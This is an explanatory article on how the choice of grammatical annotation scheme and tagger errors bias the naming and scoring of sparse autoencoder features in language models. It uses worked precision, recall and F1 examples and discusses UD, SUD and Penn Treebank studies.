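# How the choice of linguistic annotation scheme biases interpretations of learned features

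## Sparse features, treebanks and parsers

Interpretability researchers often describe what a language model has learned in grammatical terms. They find a component that is active on certain words, compare the pattern with a list of grammatical categories, and name the component after the category that fits best, such as "noun feature" or "past-tense feature". The categories come from an annotation scheme, which is a set of grammatical labels and rules for applying them to text. Linguists have created many such schemes, mostly for purposes other than studying language models, and the schemes disagree. A grammatical description of a model therefore depends on both the model and the scheme.

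A sparse feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few active units out of a very large set. Suppose a feature fires on "while" in "She stayed while I lit the fire", a sentence that *Counting trees* (2025) uses to illustrate grammatical annotation, and also on "if", "because", and the "that" of "I believe that he will come". A researcher who works with Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used cross-language scheme, would probably call it the subordinating-conjunction feature, because UD's label SCONJ covers all four words. Universal Dependencies' *SCONJ* defines the class as conjunctions that link two constructions by making one a constituent of the other.

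The same feature can get a different name under another label set. The Penn Treebank, an older collection of annotated English, has a tag called IN. SCONJ corresponds to only some of its uses, as TurkuNLP's *SCONJ* points out, and most of the others are prepositions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of features that fire unusually often, sorts the Brown Corpus tags into coarser groups and puts coordinating and subordinating conjunctions together. Under that grouping, the same feature could have been labeled simply a conjunction feature.

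UD's definition of a subordinating conjunction also covers only some uses of certain words. "Before" is a subordinating conjunction when it introduces a clause, but a preposition in "before midnight". The "that" in "the book that I read" is a pronoun. A feature that fired on every "that" and every "before" would therefore look like a faulty detector of subordinating conjunctions, even though the model may have no fault. The class also does not always match a reader's intuition. In the English treebank that TurkuNLP describes, the ten most frequent subordinating conjunctions include "for" and "of".

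### From activations to named features

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Single numbers in that list seldom have one readable meaning. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, repeat an example from earlier work, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the vector in units that people hope to find easier to read. The decomposition is

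$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the activation vector at one position in the text, and **b** is a bias vector that is the same for every input. Each **v**ᵢ is a unit vector in the model's activation space. The coefficient fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature i at that position, and the feature "fires" when fᵢ(**x**) is above zero. The last term, **ε**(**x**), is the error, the part of **x** that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Many papers call the features "latents".

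There are many more features than numbers in the vector they describe. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), which matched features of Meta's Llama-3-8B to UD word classes, used 131,072 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder of that size could copy each number into a separate feature and leave the other features at zero, but the sparsity requirement prevents this. Typically only a few dozen features are active at once, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). In the basic method, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty distorts the reconstruction somewhat, so Brinkmann and colleagues used a "gated" variant, which computes separately which features are active and how strongly.

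The autoencoder learns from raw activations without grammatical labels, and its features are numbered directions without names. To name them, a researcher runs annotated sentences through the model, records each feature's coefficient at each word, and compares the coefficients with the labels. This comparison requires a convention for matching activations to words, because models split words into pieces and annotators label whole words. Bondielli and colleagues use the activations of the leftmost piece.

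Studies compare features with annotated labels in several ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which used an artificial language with known word classes, computed an F1 score for each feature, which combines precision (how many of the feature's firings fall on the class) with recall (how much of the class it covers). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* instead used a word's tag group to predict whether the feature fires. Brinkmann and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. They trained one for each combination of a grammatical concept (e.g., gender) and a language, on labels from UD treebanks in 23 languages. They then estimated how much each sparse feature influenced the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. A feature in that study therefore counts as a gender feature because it influences a classifier trained on UD's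 gender labels.

Each of these procedures produces a feature description, a statement in words or labels of what makes the feature active. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* calls for rigour about what it means for a feature to "mean" something, given that language models have no senses and do not use language as people do. The same caution applies to labels. A high score shows that the feature's firings and the label coincide on a particular body of text, but the model's category may still have different boundaries from the linguists' category.

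### Word classes, heads and treebanks

UD began in 2014 as an attempt to annotate many languages consistently. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes its second version, which has a fixed list of 17 word classes (noun, verb, determiner, subordinating conjunction and so on) and 37 types of relation between words. Annotators may leave a class unused in a given language but may not add one. Finer distinctions, such as number, tense and gender, go into a separate layer of features. These features are grammatical properties of words and are unrelated to sparse features.

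The relations form a dependency tree, in which every word except a single root depends on exactly one other word, its head. In "She stayed while I lit the fire", the root is "stayed". "She" depends on "stayed" as its subject, and "lit" depends on "stayed" as the verb of an adverbial clause. "While", "I" and "fire" depend on "lit" as its marker, subject and object. "The" depends on "fire".

Some of these links reflect claims about grammar, while others exist only because the annotation must form a tree. UD's designers regard two verbs joined by "and" as equal in status, but a tree cannot represent this, so by convention the second verb depends on the first. Nivre and colleagues concede that many relations in the inventory are better regarded as technical devices for fitting flat structures into a tree. If a sparse feature fired alike on both verbs in "buy and eat an apple", it would fail to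 match the relation that links them, even though the designers also regard the verbs as equal.

A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated in this way, usually with some human checking. Evaluations treat its label for each word or relation, called the gold label, as correct. *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release, and the May 2026 release holds about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Universal Dependencies, 2026). Most single treebanks are far smaller. GUM, the English treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used, has 252,284 tokens, so a feature that fires on one word in ten thousand would fire there about 25 times.

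### Parsers and attachment scores

Researchers who need more text than a treebank offers can label it by machine. A tagger assigns word classes, and a parser assigns the whole tree. Both usually learn from treebanks. LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, a Czech archive of language data, distributes models for the UDPipe parser that were trained only on UD data and cover 94 treebanks in 61 languages. Newer parsers may be language models. For example, *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) starts from a parser built on multilingual large language models and trained on 40 UD treebanks. Either way, the parser learns the annotation scheme and any habits of the annotators along with the language.

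Two scores measure how well a parser reproduces the gold tree. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the correct head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share that receive both the correct head and the correct relation. Suppose a parser, given "She stayed while I lit the fire", wrongly attaches "while" to "stayed". It correctly attaches "lit" to "stayed" but mislabels the clause as a complement, like the "that" clause in "I believe that he will come". Leaving out the full stop, six of the seven words have the right head, so the UAS is 86%. Five have both the right head and the right relation, so the LAS is 71%.

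An average of this kind can hide a parser's weakness in one category. In the example, the parser got the subjects, the object and the article right, and both of its mistakes, the wrong head for "while" and the wrong relation for "lit", concern subordination. The UD parsers trained for 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) give an idea of ordinary performance. They averaged a UAS of 89.9 and an LAS of 86.5, so about one word in seven had the wrong head or relation, on text of the same kind as the training text.

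### One sentence under two schemes

The gold tree depends on the scheme too. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) is a variant of UD in which many function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries, become heads. Kulmizev and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the sentence "The dog has chased the cat from the room". The table gives each word's head under the two schemes.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
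|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog |
| dog | chased | has |
| has | chased | (root) |
| chased | (root) | has |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | chased |
| from | room | chased |
| the | room | room |
| room | chased | from |

In UD the root is "chased", "room" depends directly on it, and "from" depends on "room" as a sort of case marker. In SUD the root is "has", "from" depends on "chased", and "room" depends on "from". *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) also attaches the subject to the auxiliary, with which it agrees. Its conversion rules leave arguments on the main verb but, for simplicity, attach modifiers to the auxiliary, so "from" would depend on "has" instead if an annotator regarded "from the room" as a modifier.

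Only four of the nine words have the same head in both columns, so a parser that produced the SUD tree perfectly would score a UAS of 44% against the UD tree. But six of the eight links between words coincide if one ignores which word is the head, because both trees link "has" with "chased" and "from" with "room", in opposite directions. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), a study of the distances between linked words, relies on the fact that the distance is the same whichever word is the head. A method that looks for heads will therefore find more disagreement between UD and SUD than one that looks for connected pairs.

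Both designs have reasons behind them. UD gives priority to links between content words because these vary less across languages. English marks definiteness with a separate word, "the", Swedish uses an ending, and Czech leaves it unmarked, but a tree built on links between nouns and verbs looks similar in all three. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* acknowledges that making function words dependents is "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar", and proposes treating the link between a function word and its content word as something other than a dependency in the narrow sense.

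Gerdes and colleagues instead use a substitution criterion, under which the head of a phrase determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary slept" is a sentence and "To Mary slept" is not, so "Mary" cannot be the head of "to Mary", and they make "to" the head. By the same test, "the" might be the head of "the boy", as some theories hold, because "boy" and "the boy" occur in different places. They keep the noun as head, as UD does, so SUD also contains conventions that its own criterion does not determine.

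The two schemes also differ in their relation labels. In an example from Gerdes and colleagues, UD uses a different relation for the complement of "consider" in each of "I consider this point", "I consider to leave" and "I consider that you leave", because the first complement is a noun phrase and the other two are different types of clause. SUD groups all three under one main label, on the principle that items competing for the same position have the same function. A sparse feature that fired on all three would match the SUD label well but each UD label only partially. A researcher using UD might conclude that the model mixes up distinct relations, while one using SUD might conclude that it has a clean notion of complement.

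UD and SUD trees differ in shape but hold nearly the same information. The SUD project describes conversion between the schemes as nearly perfect in both directions. In the English treebank that Kulmizev and colleagues used, the longest path from the root to a leaf averages 3.48 links under UD and 5.11 under SUD, while the average distance between a word and its head is 3.13 words under UD and 2.94 under SUD. A feature or probe that corresponds closely to one shape may correspond poorly to the other, and Kulmizev and colleagues tested which shape better fits the internal representations of language models.

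The Prague Dependency Treebank, a Czech project older than UD, uses another scheme. It makes auxiliaries dependents of the verb, as UD does, and prepositions heads of their nouns, as SUD does. In the English sentence, the Prague rules would keep "chased" as the root and put "from" between "chased" and "room". *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (Mikulová, Štěpánková and colleagues, 2026) describes the treebank's conversion to UD.

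### What a label carries

The labels that researchers match to sparse features reflect the annotation scheme's definitions, the annotators' decisions and, if the labelling was automatic, the parser's errors. Each of these can make a feature look better or worse than it is, and each needs a different remedy.

A scheme's definitions affect how features are interpreted even if every annotator follows them perfectly. Traditional Czech grammar has no class of determiners, and the Prague treebank tags the Czech word "to" ("the" or "it") as a pronoun. The treebank's UD version always tags it as a determiner, even where it stands alone as an object. A feature that fires on "to" would therefore be called a pronoun feature under one scheme and a determiner feature under the other. Attachment scores can't reveal this effect because they are computed against the gold tree, which is assumed to be correct.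 Detecting it requires repeating the analysis under a second scheme.

Annotators have to use their own judgment where a scheme's definitions don't settle a case. UD allows a frozen expression such as "so that" to count as a single multiword unit, with "that" depending on "so" through a special relation. But expressions freeze gradually, and according to UD's guidelines, setting the cut-off will sometimes require "somewhat arbitrary conventions" for each language, so two careful teams could draw the line in different places. Annotators also make decisions when they convert an existing treebank to a new scheme. In the Czech conversion, Mikulová and colleagues tagged every occurrence of "být" ("to be") as an auxiliary, on the grounds that only a small minority could pass as full verbs under UD's guidelines. The gold label for that minority was chosen for convenience, so a feature that correctly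 separated the two uses would be marked wrong on those cases.

A parser makes a mistake when its output differs from the answer that the annotators would have given. These mistakes depend on the parser's training and on the kind of text, so they can vary within a single study even when the scheme stays fixed. If the parser is itself built on a language model, as in Matsuda and Asahara's work, a feature and a parser's label might agree partly because two language models have learned the same patterns from similar text. A comparison with the parser's output alone could not show whether this happens to any serious extent.

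In practice the sources overlap, because some treebanks began as parser output. Universal Dependencies describes its treebank of Czech poetry as text that UDPipe parsed and people then corrected. Correctors may miss some of the parser's mistakes, which then remain as gold labels. A parser trained on those labels will reproduce the mistakes without lowering its score when its developers test it on more of the same treebank.

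### How much research rests on such labels

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the fullest count of research on syntax in language models. It covers 3,074 results from 337 articles, selected from 636 candidates and running to July 2025, that test syntactic knowledge in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The paper sorts the subject matter into 11 categories and finds very uneven coverage. Most work concerns formal syntax: parts of speech, dependency and constituent structure, agreement, hierarchical structure and word order. Negation, coreference and ellipsis have received much less attention. One reason the paper gives is that the popular phenomena are relatively easy to study with existing language-processing tools, especially in English, so the available labels have apparently influenced what researchers look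 for.

Accordingly, 69% of the articles test only English, and 91% include it. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. About 59% of the studies use only models that, like BERT, read a sentence in both directions, while 28% use only models that predict the next word, as today's chatbots do. Much of the evidence therefore concerns older and smaller models than those now in use.

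The studies include 147 that use probes, alone or with other techniques, and 140 that are "mechanistic", meaning that they examine internal components such as neurons or layers; some are both. Of the probing studies, 85% report recovering syntactic information, and 79% of the mechanistic papers report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may inflate the 85% figure. They also note that probes succeed at about the same rate for every phenomenon, while the models' behaviour is clearly better on some phenomena than on others, so a probe's success is poor evidence of how well a model handles the labelled phenomenon. Only 19% of the methods in the database intervene on the model to see what changes; the rest are observational.

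Probing also probably depends on annotated text more than other methods do. It is the dominant method for studying parts of speech and dependency structure, and probing studies use natural text more often than purpose-built sentences, which Graichen and colleagues connect with the ready availability of part-of-speech annotation. Kulmizev and colleagues complained in 2020 that many interpretability studies train and test their probes on UD without mentioning that it rests on disputed theoretical assumptions. It is unclear how many of the 337 articles do this, because the review separates natural text from controlled stimuli but has no category for the annotation scheme.

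## How definitions and errors in the labels change a feature's score

Researchers who match a sparse feature to a grammatical category usually express the match in three numbers. Let F be the set of words on which the feature fires and C the set of words that carry the category's label. Precision (P) is the share of F that lies in C, recall (R) is the share of C that lies in F, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

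$$P=\frac{|F\cap C|}{|F|},\qquad R=\frac{|F\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|F\cap C|}{|F|+|C|}$$

If a feature fires on four words, three of them nouns, in a text with six nouns, its precision for nouns is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the smaller of the two. A feature that fires on every word has perfect recall, and one that fires on only one noun has perfect precision, but both have a low F1.

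The last form of the formula is symmetric in F and C, so swapping them leaves F1 unchanged. A mismatch therefore lowers F1 by the same amount whether the error is in the feature or in the labels.

### One feature under several definitions

A hypothetical feature fires on 1,000 uses of "after", "before" and "since" and on nothing else. A noun phrase follows in 700 of them ("before the party") and a clause in the other 300 ("before the party started"). English UD treebanks normally tag the 700 as ADP (adposition, which includes prepositions) and the 300 as SCONJ (subordinating conjunction), so the feature's precision is 0.70 for ADP and 0.30 for SCONJ. The Penn Treebank tag IN covers both uses, so the feature's precision for IN is 1.00. A researcher with UD labels might report a noisy preposition detector or a unit that mixes two categories, even though the same firings all belong to one category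 under Penn labels.

Santorini (1990), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*, defends the merged IN tag by saying that the distinction "is not lost". An IN before a noun phrase or prepositional phrase is a preposition, and an IN before a clause is a conjunction, so the difference can be recovered from context. Besides merging categories, Penn groups some words differently from UD. "When" is IN if it means "if", as in "I like it when you make dinner for me", and a question adverb if it refers to time. "To" has its own tag, whether it is a preposition or an infinitive marker, and this alone would lower the precision under Penn of a feature that fired on every preposition, including "to".

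Universal Dependencies (UD) also leaves some tagging decisions to annotators. Its *Universal POS tags* discusses words like "before" and "after" that introduce both noun phrases and clauses. If one function clearly dominates, annotators should use its tag everywhere and show the difference only in the relation label, which is "case" before a noun phrase and "mark" before a clause. If both functions are equally regular, the tag may alternate. Suppose a team decided that 700 uses before noun phrases and 300 before clauses counted as clear dominance. They would tag all 1,000 uses as ADP, and the feature's precision for ADP would rise from 0.70 to 1.00 with the same model, text and scheme.

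Real counts raise the same problem as the invented ones. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for the English Web Treebank lists the three words together as ADP 266 times, SCONJ 322 times and adverbs 54 times. A feature that fired on all 642 would have a precision of 0.50 for SCONJ and 0.41 for ADP. Its recall for SCONJ would be only 0.07, because the treebank has 4,621 words in that class, including every conjunction "that" and "if". Its F1 for SCONJ would be 0.12. The treebank also uses both tags for words that mostly have one function. "Of" is ADP 4,229 times and SCONJ 158 times, as in "I was thinking of converting it to a hover vehicle".

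Some grammarians reject the division altogether. Traditional grammar defines a preposition as a word that governs a noun or pronoun, which excludes the "before" of "before the party started". Huddleston and Pullum (2017), in *Prepositions and preposition phrases*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, instead treat prepositions as heads of phrases that, like verbs and nouns, take many kinds of dependents. "Believe" takes a noun phrase in "I believe him" and a clause in "I believe that he will come", and it is a verb in both. By the same reasoning, "before" can be a preposition whatever follows it. Xposition's *what counts as an adposition*, a guideline for annotators that draws on Huddleston and Pullum, also counts the "before" of "It rained before" as an adposition, though nothing follows it.

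In *CGELBank*, Reynolds, Arora and Schneider (2022) annotate a small treebank according to the Cambridge grammar and list the grammar's tests for prepositions. Prepositions mostly don't inflect, and new ones rarely appear. Most accept "right" as a modifier, and their phrases can usually modify nouns or verbs and can follow "be" but not "become". "Before" accepts "right" whether a noun phrase or a clause follows it, as in "right before the party" and "right before the party started". The treebank therefore gives "before", "because" and the conditional "if" the same tag, P. It tags words such as "that", "whether" and the "if" that means "whether" separately, as subordinators. UD's SCONJ contains members of both classes, so the two schemes disagree about conjunctions as well as prepositions.

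The invented feature has a precision of 1.00 under the Cambridge grammar, as it does under Penn, but for a different reason. Penn merged two classes that Santorini still regarded as distinct, while Huddleston and Pullum hold that these uses belong to a single class. Delhem, in *Prépositions, adverbes et conjonctions en anglais*, also gives "after", "before" and "since" a unified analysis, and regards word classes mainly as a tool for describing grammar more easily, not as an objective reality. UD's distinction still reflects a real difference between noun phrases and clauses. The dispute is over whether that difference belongs to the word "before" or only to what follows it.

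The dispute matters more for models that process text from left to right, as most current language models do. At the word "before", such a model's activations depend only on that word and the preceding text. "It rained before the party" and "It rained before the party started" are identical through "party", so any feature must have the same activation on "before" in both, but UD gives the two words different tags. At best, the feature's activation could reflect which continuation is likely given the earlier text. Llama-3-8B, in which Bondielli and colleagues observed overlap between the features for SCONJ and ADP, processes text this way. A precision of 0.70 might therefore result from the direction of reading rather than from a failure to distinguish the grammatical categories.

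### A perfect feature and an imperfect tagger

Errors in the labels can distort a feature's score in a similar way, even if everyone accepts the definitions. In a second invented example, 2,000 words out of 100,000 belong to a category, about the same share as SCONJ in the English Web Treebank. A tagger finds 95% of them, or 1,900, and wrongly gives the label to 0.5% of the other 98,000 words, or 490. It is right about this category on 99.4% of all words.

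Now suppose that a feature fires on exactly the 2,000 true members. The tagger labelled 1,900 of them, so the feature's precision against the tagger's labels is 0.95. But the tagger applied the label to 2,390 words, so the feature's recall is 1,900/2,390, or about 0.79, and its F1 is about 0.87. A second feature that fires on exactly the tagger's 2,390 words, mistakes included, scores 1.00 on all three measures. Against the true categories, the first feature has an F1 of 1.00 and the second has an F1 of about 0.87.

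Most of the loss comes from the 490 false labels. There are 49 words outside the category for every word inside it, so even a very low error rate on the words outside produces many false labels. The effect grows as the category gets rarer. The table shows how a perfect feature scores at different category frequencies when the tagger's two error rates stay fixed.

| True members in 100,000 words | Words the tagger labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
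|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,400 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 2,390 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 689 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

In the example, the model represents every category perfectly, but a researcher who compared the three scores might conclude that it represents common categories cleanly and rare ones badly.

Real features are imperfect, which makes a middling score harder to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data in which the true features are known, so its labels contain no errors. The best type of autoencoder peaked at an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97. An F1 of 0.87 could therefore come from a perfect feature and a fairly good tagger, or from a typical good feature and perfect labels. The gap between precision and recall is not enough to tell these cases apart, because it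 also depends on how many features the autoencoder is trained to have active at once. In *SynthSAEBench*, autoencoders with more active features had higher recall and lower precision.

### Choosing the best of 100,000 features

Researchers usually score every feature in the autoencoder, often more than 100,000 of them, and keep those with the highest scores. If the labels contain errors, this procedure can favour features whose activations match the incorrect labels.

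In the example, the perfect feature scores 0.866. A feature that never fires outside the true category can score slightly higher, but only by missing members that the tagger also missed. The best such feature fires on exactly the 1,900 members that the tagger found and scores 0.886. Any feature with a higher score must fire on some of the words that the tagger wrongly labelled. The search therefore gives candidates higher scores for reproducing the tagger's mistakes.

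Whether a candidate is likely to do so depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a feature fires on f words, the tagger labels t words, and the two sets share h words, so that F1 is 2h/(f + t). Let the feature also fire on one more word, which has a probability p of carrying the label. The expected F1 becomes 2(h + p)/(f + t + 1), which is higher than before only if

$$p>\frac{h}{f+t}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

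This threshold is about 0.43 for the perfect feature, so extra firings raise its score only on words that the tagger labels at least that often.

If the tagger's errors are random, every word outside the category has the same 0.5% chance of a false label, far below the threshold. Suppose a feature fired on all the true members and 100 unrelated words. On average, half of one of those 100 words would have a false label, and the feature would need 44 to score higher than the perfect feature. That would not happen by chance, even with 100,000 candidates. Random errors lower the perfect feature's score to 0.87, but they also lower the other features' scores, so it still scores higher than any feature that differs from it substantially. They can change the order of features that are nearly tied.

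Systematic errors fall repeatedly on the same words or constructions. Suppose 300 of the 490 false labels fall on "like", which occurs 400 times outside the category. The tagger then mislabels 75% of those uses, well above the threshold. A feature that fires on the whole category and also on those 400 uses has an F1 of 0.92 against the tagger's labels. It scores higher than the perfect feature, although one in six of its firings is wrong. The threshold is lower for a rare category. It is about 0.21 in the last row of the table, so a feature could outscore the perfect one by also firing on a word that the tagger mislabels 25% of the time.

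A model can learn such a feature without imitating taggers, because the feature only has to group "like" with the category. Universal Dependencies records "like" under seven word classes in the English Web Treebank, including preposition, verb and subordinating conjunction. A tagger can easily mislabel a word with so many uses, and a feature that responds partly to the word's form would err in the same direction. Having 100,000 features to choose from also makes such a match much more likely than it would be for any one feature.

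In a control experiment, Bondielli and colleagues assigned each distinct word form a random word class, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it from the sparse features. The probe reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real labels. It could combine many features, so single features might not do as well. Still, the result shows that labels with no grammatical basis can be fairly predictable from sparse features if each word form always has the same label. Labels chosen at random for each occurrence would have given the probe no such pattern to learn.

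The usual precaution is to choose the feature on one body of text and score it again on another. This removes the effect of luck, but if the same tagger labels both texts, its systematic mistakes reappear in the second and the wrong feature scores highest again. Looking only at words where the feature and the tagger disagree doesn't help either, because the feature that copies the tagger has no disagreements. Someone has to check a sample of the agreements by hand. About one in five of the copying feature's firings is a mistake, so a random sample of 50 would contain about ten mistakes.

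The same analysis applies to the invented "before" feature. To someone who accepts Huddleston and Pullum's grammar, UD's SCONJ tag on "before" is a consistent mistake on a particular group of words, and a search with UD labels will favour features that separate words where UD does. A hand check can expose the tagger's errors, but it would not change the SCONJ tag, because UD's annotators would confirm it every time.

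### Syntactic representations and linguistic data

The underlying problem is that syntactic representations are not linguistic data, as Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) point out in *Schrödinger's Tree*. They separate a sentence's structure from its "coding properties", such as word order, function words and inflection, which partly express that structure. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", position identifies the subject. The Finnish equivalent uses a case ending, and its words can appear in other orders. Anyone can observe the word order and the endings, but linguists have to infer the abstract structure.

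Linguists have good evidence that sentences have hierarchical structure. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, so the words and their order can't determine the meaning alone. Linguists also test which groups of words can move or be replaced together. According to Kulmizev and Nivre, hardly anyone now disputes that this structure exists, but theories differ in what they assume about it and how they represent it. A tree in a treebank is therefore one theory's analysis of a sentence. If researchers evaluate a model against that tree, their conclusions depend on the analysis being right.

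Kulmizev and Nivre therefore prefer, other things being equal, methods that do not assume a particular representation. They think this matters even more when software produced the labels, since parsing errors can make even a sound scheme misleading. To show how averages hide such errors, they cite earlier work in which parsers with respectable overall scores had almost no success on certain constructions. But they don't recommend giving up labels, because some questions are hard to study without them and a critical researcher can still learn from the results.

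They also ask how to tell whether a score means that a model has or lacks syntactic knowledge, and they call for informative baselines. For example, the "before" feature's precision of 0.30 for SCONJ sounds poor, but if SCONJ made up 2% of the words in the text, as in the English Web Treebank, it would be 15 times the precision of a feature that fired at random. A researcher could accurately describe the feature either as strongly associated with subordinating conjunctions or as wrong 70% of the time it fires.

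The argument applies more to function words, on which the theories disagree, than to common nouns. All three schemes call "dog" a noun, so the score of a feature that fires on common nouns depends little on the choice of scheme.

### What conversion between schemes preserves

Two annotation schemes contain the same information if the labels in each determine the labels in the other, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperature. UD and SUD come close to this, since programs can convert each into the other almost perfectly. One could therefore argue that the choice between such schemes matters little.

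Reynolds and colleagues provide a way to measure how far the reply extends to more distant schemes. They calculated the entropy of their word classes, which is the average uncertainty about a word's class in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). For classes X and another scheme's tags Y, the uncertainty that remains once Y is known is

$$H(X\mid Y)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}$$

In their sample of about 3,000 words, the Cambridge-style classes had an entropy of 2.87 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice between seven equally likely classes. Knowing a word's UD tag reduced this to 0.42 bits, a drop of about 85%, and knowing its Penn tag reduced it to 0.38 bits, a drop of about 87%. Penn has more tags, however, and a finer set tends to predict better for that reason alone. These figures support the reply for most words, but the remaining uncertainty came mainly from determiners,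 prepositions and subordinators, the words on which the schemes disagree in principle.

Two annotation schemes can disagree about many heads and still be easy to convert. UD and CGELBank agree on the head of only 46.6% of words, and on none of the standard prepositions, but a rule that reverses the link between a preposition and its noun would remove much of the difference. Other differences lose information in conversion. "Quickly dress and cook the chicken" can mean that only the dressing should be quick, or that both should. UD gives both readings the same tree, while the Cambridge analysis that CGELBank follows separates them. UD also makes a distinction that CGELBank doesn't. It marks the "it" of "It is clear that there is more work to do" as a word with no reference, while CGELBank treats it as an ordinary subject. Kulmizev and Nivre describe conversion between theoretical frameworks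 as usually "heuristic and lossy", and conclude that the frameworks' representations are not strictly commensurable.

Where conversion between schemes does work, a finding that a model contains some information can carry over from one scheme to the other. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a use of "before" is ADP or SCONJ, it can also identify IN, because it only has to accept either answer. The opposite inference is less safe, because a model that represents "before" as IN may not represent whether a clause follows, and Santorini's rule recovers the distinction only when the next words are visible. In a model that reads from left to right, that information may be absent at "before" and present a few words later, at "started", so a researcher who looked only at "before" could wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

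The reply does not work for claims that a single feature represents a single category. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 1,000 uses from the earlier example are the only members of the three categories in the text. One model has a single feature that fires on all 1,000. A second model, which processes text in both directions, has one feature that fires on the 700 uses before a noun phrase and another that fires on the 300 before a clause. The table gives the F1 of each feature.

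| Feature fires on | ADP | SCONJ | IN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 uses (first model) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| The 700 before a noun phrase (second model) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.82 |
| The 300 before a clause (second model) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

With UD labels, the second model has two features that each match a category perfectly, and the first has one feature that mixes the two categories. With Penn labels, the first model's feature matches perfectly, and the second model has two features that each cover part of one category. A perfect conversion between the schemes would not change this, because F1 compares one feature with one label, and conversion changes which uses fall under a label. A probe avoids the problem by adding the second model's two features together to recover Penn's IN label. That doesn't help someone who claims that the second model has a subordinating-conjunction feature, because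 the claim is about one feature and the category it matches.

Repeating the analysis under a second annotation scheme shows how a feature's score depends on the scheme. But it also gives every feature more categories to match, so reporting only the best match would make the selection problem worse. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the scores under all the schemes, including low scores.

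## Studies that score sparse features against treebank labels

Bondielli and colleagues looked for sparse features of Llama-3-8B that correspond to each of UD's 17 word classes. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that correspond to finer properties, such as tense and gender, in 23 languages. Both studies used UD labels to choose the features and to evaluate them, so the labels influenced the results more than a reader would infer from the final scores.

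### Word classes in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues ran the GUM treebank through the model and took the activations at layer 30, near the output. GUM covers many kinds of English, including academic papers, blogs, news and legal texts, and every word in it has one of the 17 classes. They then used a published autoencoder from EleutherAI to turn the activations into sparse features. Nearly all of the autoencoder's features, 130,246 in total, fired at least once on the treebank.

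For each class, the researchers trained a probe to separate words of that class from all others. The probe uses a weighted sum of the feature coefficients at a word to estimate whether the word belongs to the class. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to exactly zero, but the noun probe still used 10,043 features and the coordinating-conjunction probe used 645. The researchers then ranked each probe's features by weight and set aside those with negative weights, which count as evidence against the class.

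To find how many of the top-ranked features a class needs, they defined a measure called coverage. If T_c is the set of words that GUM assigns to class c, the coverage of the top k features is

$$\text{coverage}(c,k)=\frac{\text{number of words in } T_c \text{ on which one or more of the top } k \text{ features fire}}{\text{number of words in } T_c}$$

Suppose the top determiner feature fires on 80% of determiners and the next one fires on half of the rest. Coverage is then 0.80 for k = 1 and 0.90 for k = 2. The researchers added features until coverage reached 0.95, and those features formed the class's group. The 17 groups together contain 498 features, 12% of which belong to more than one group.

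Every step of this procedure depends on the treebank. Its classes are what the probes are trained to predict, its labels are the training data and therefore determine how the features are ranked, and the same labels define the words each group has to cover. A feature that tracks a grammatical distinction absent from UD can be among the 498 only if it also helps to predict a UD class.

Coverage is a form of recall, so a single feature that fired on every word would give any class a coverage of 1. The ranking partly protects against this, because such a feature would not help a probe separate one class from the others and would probably get a low weight.

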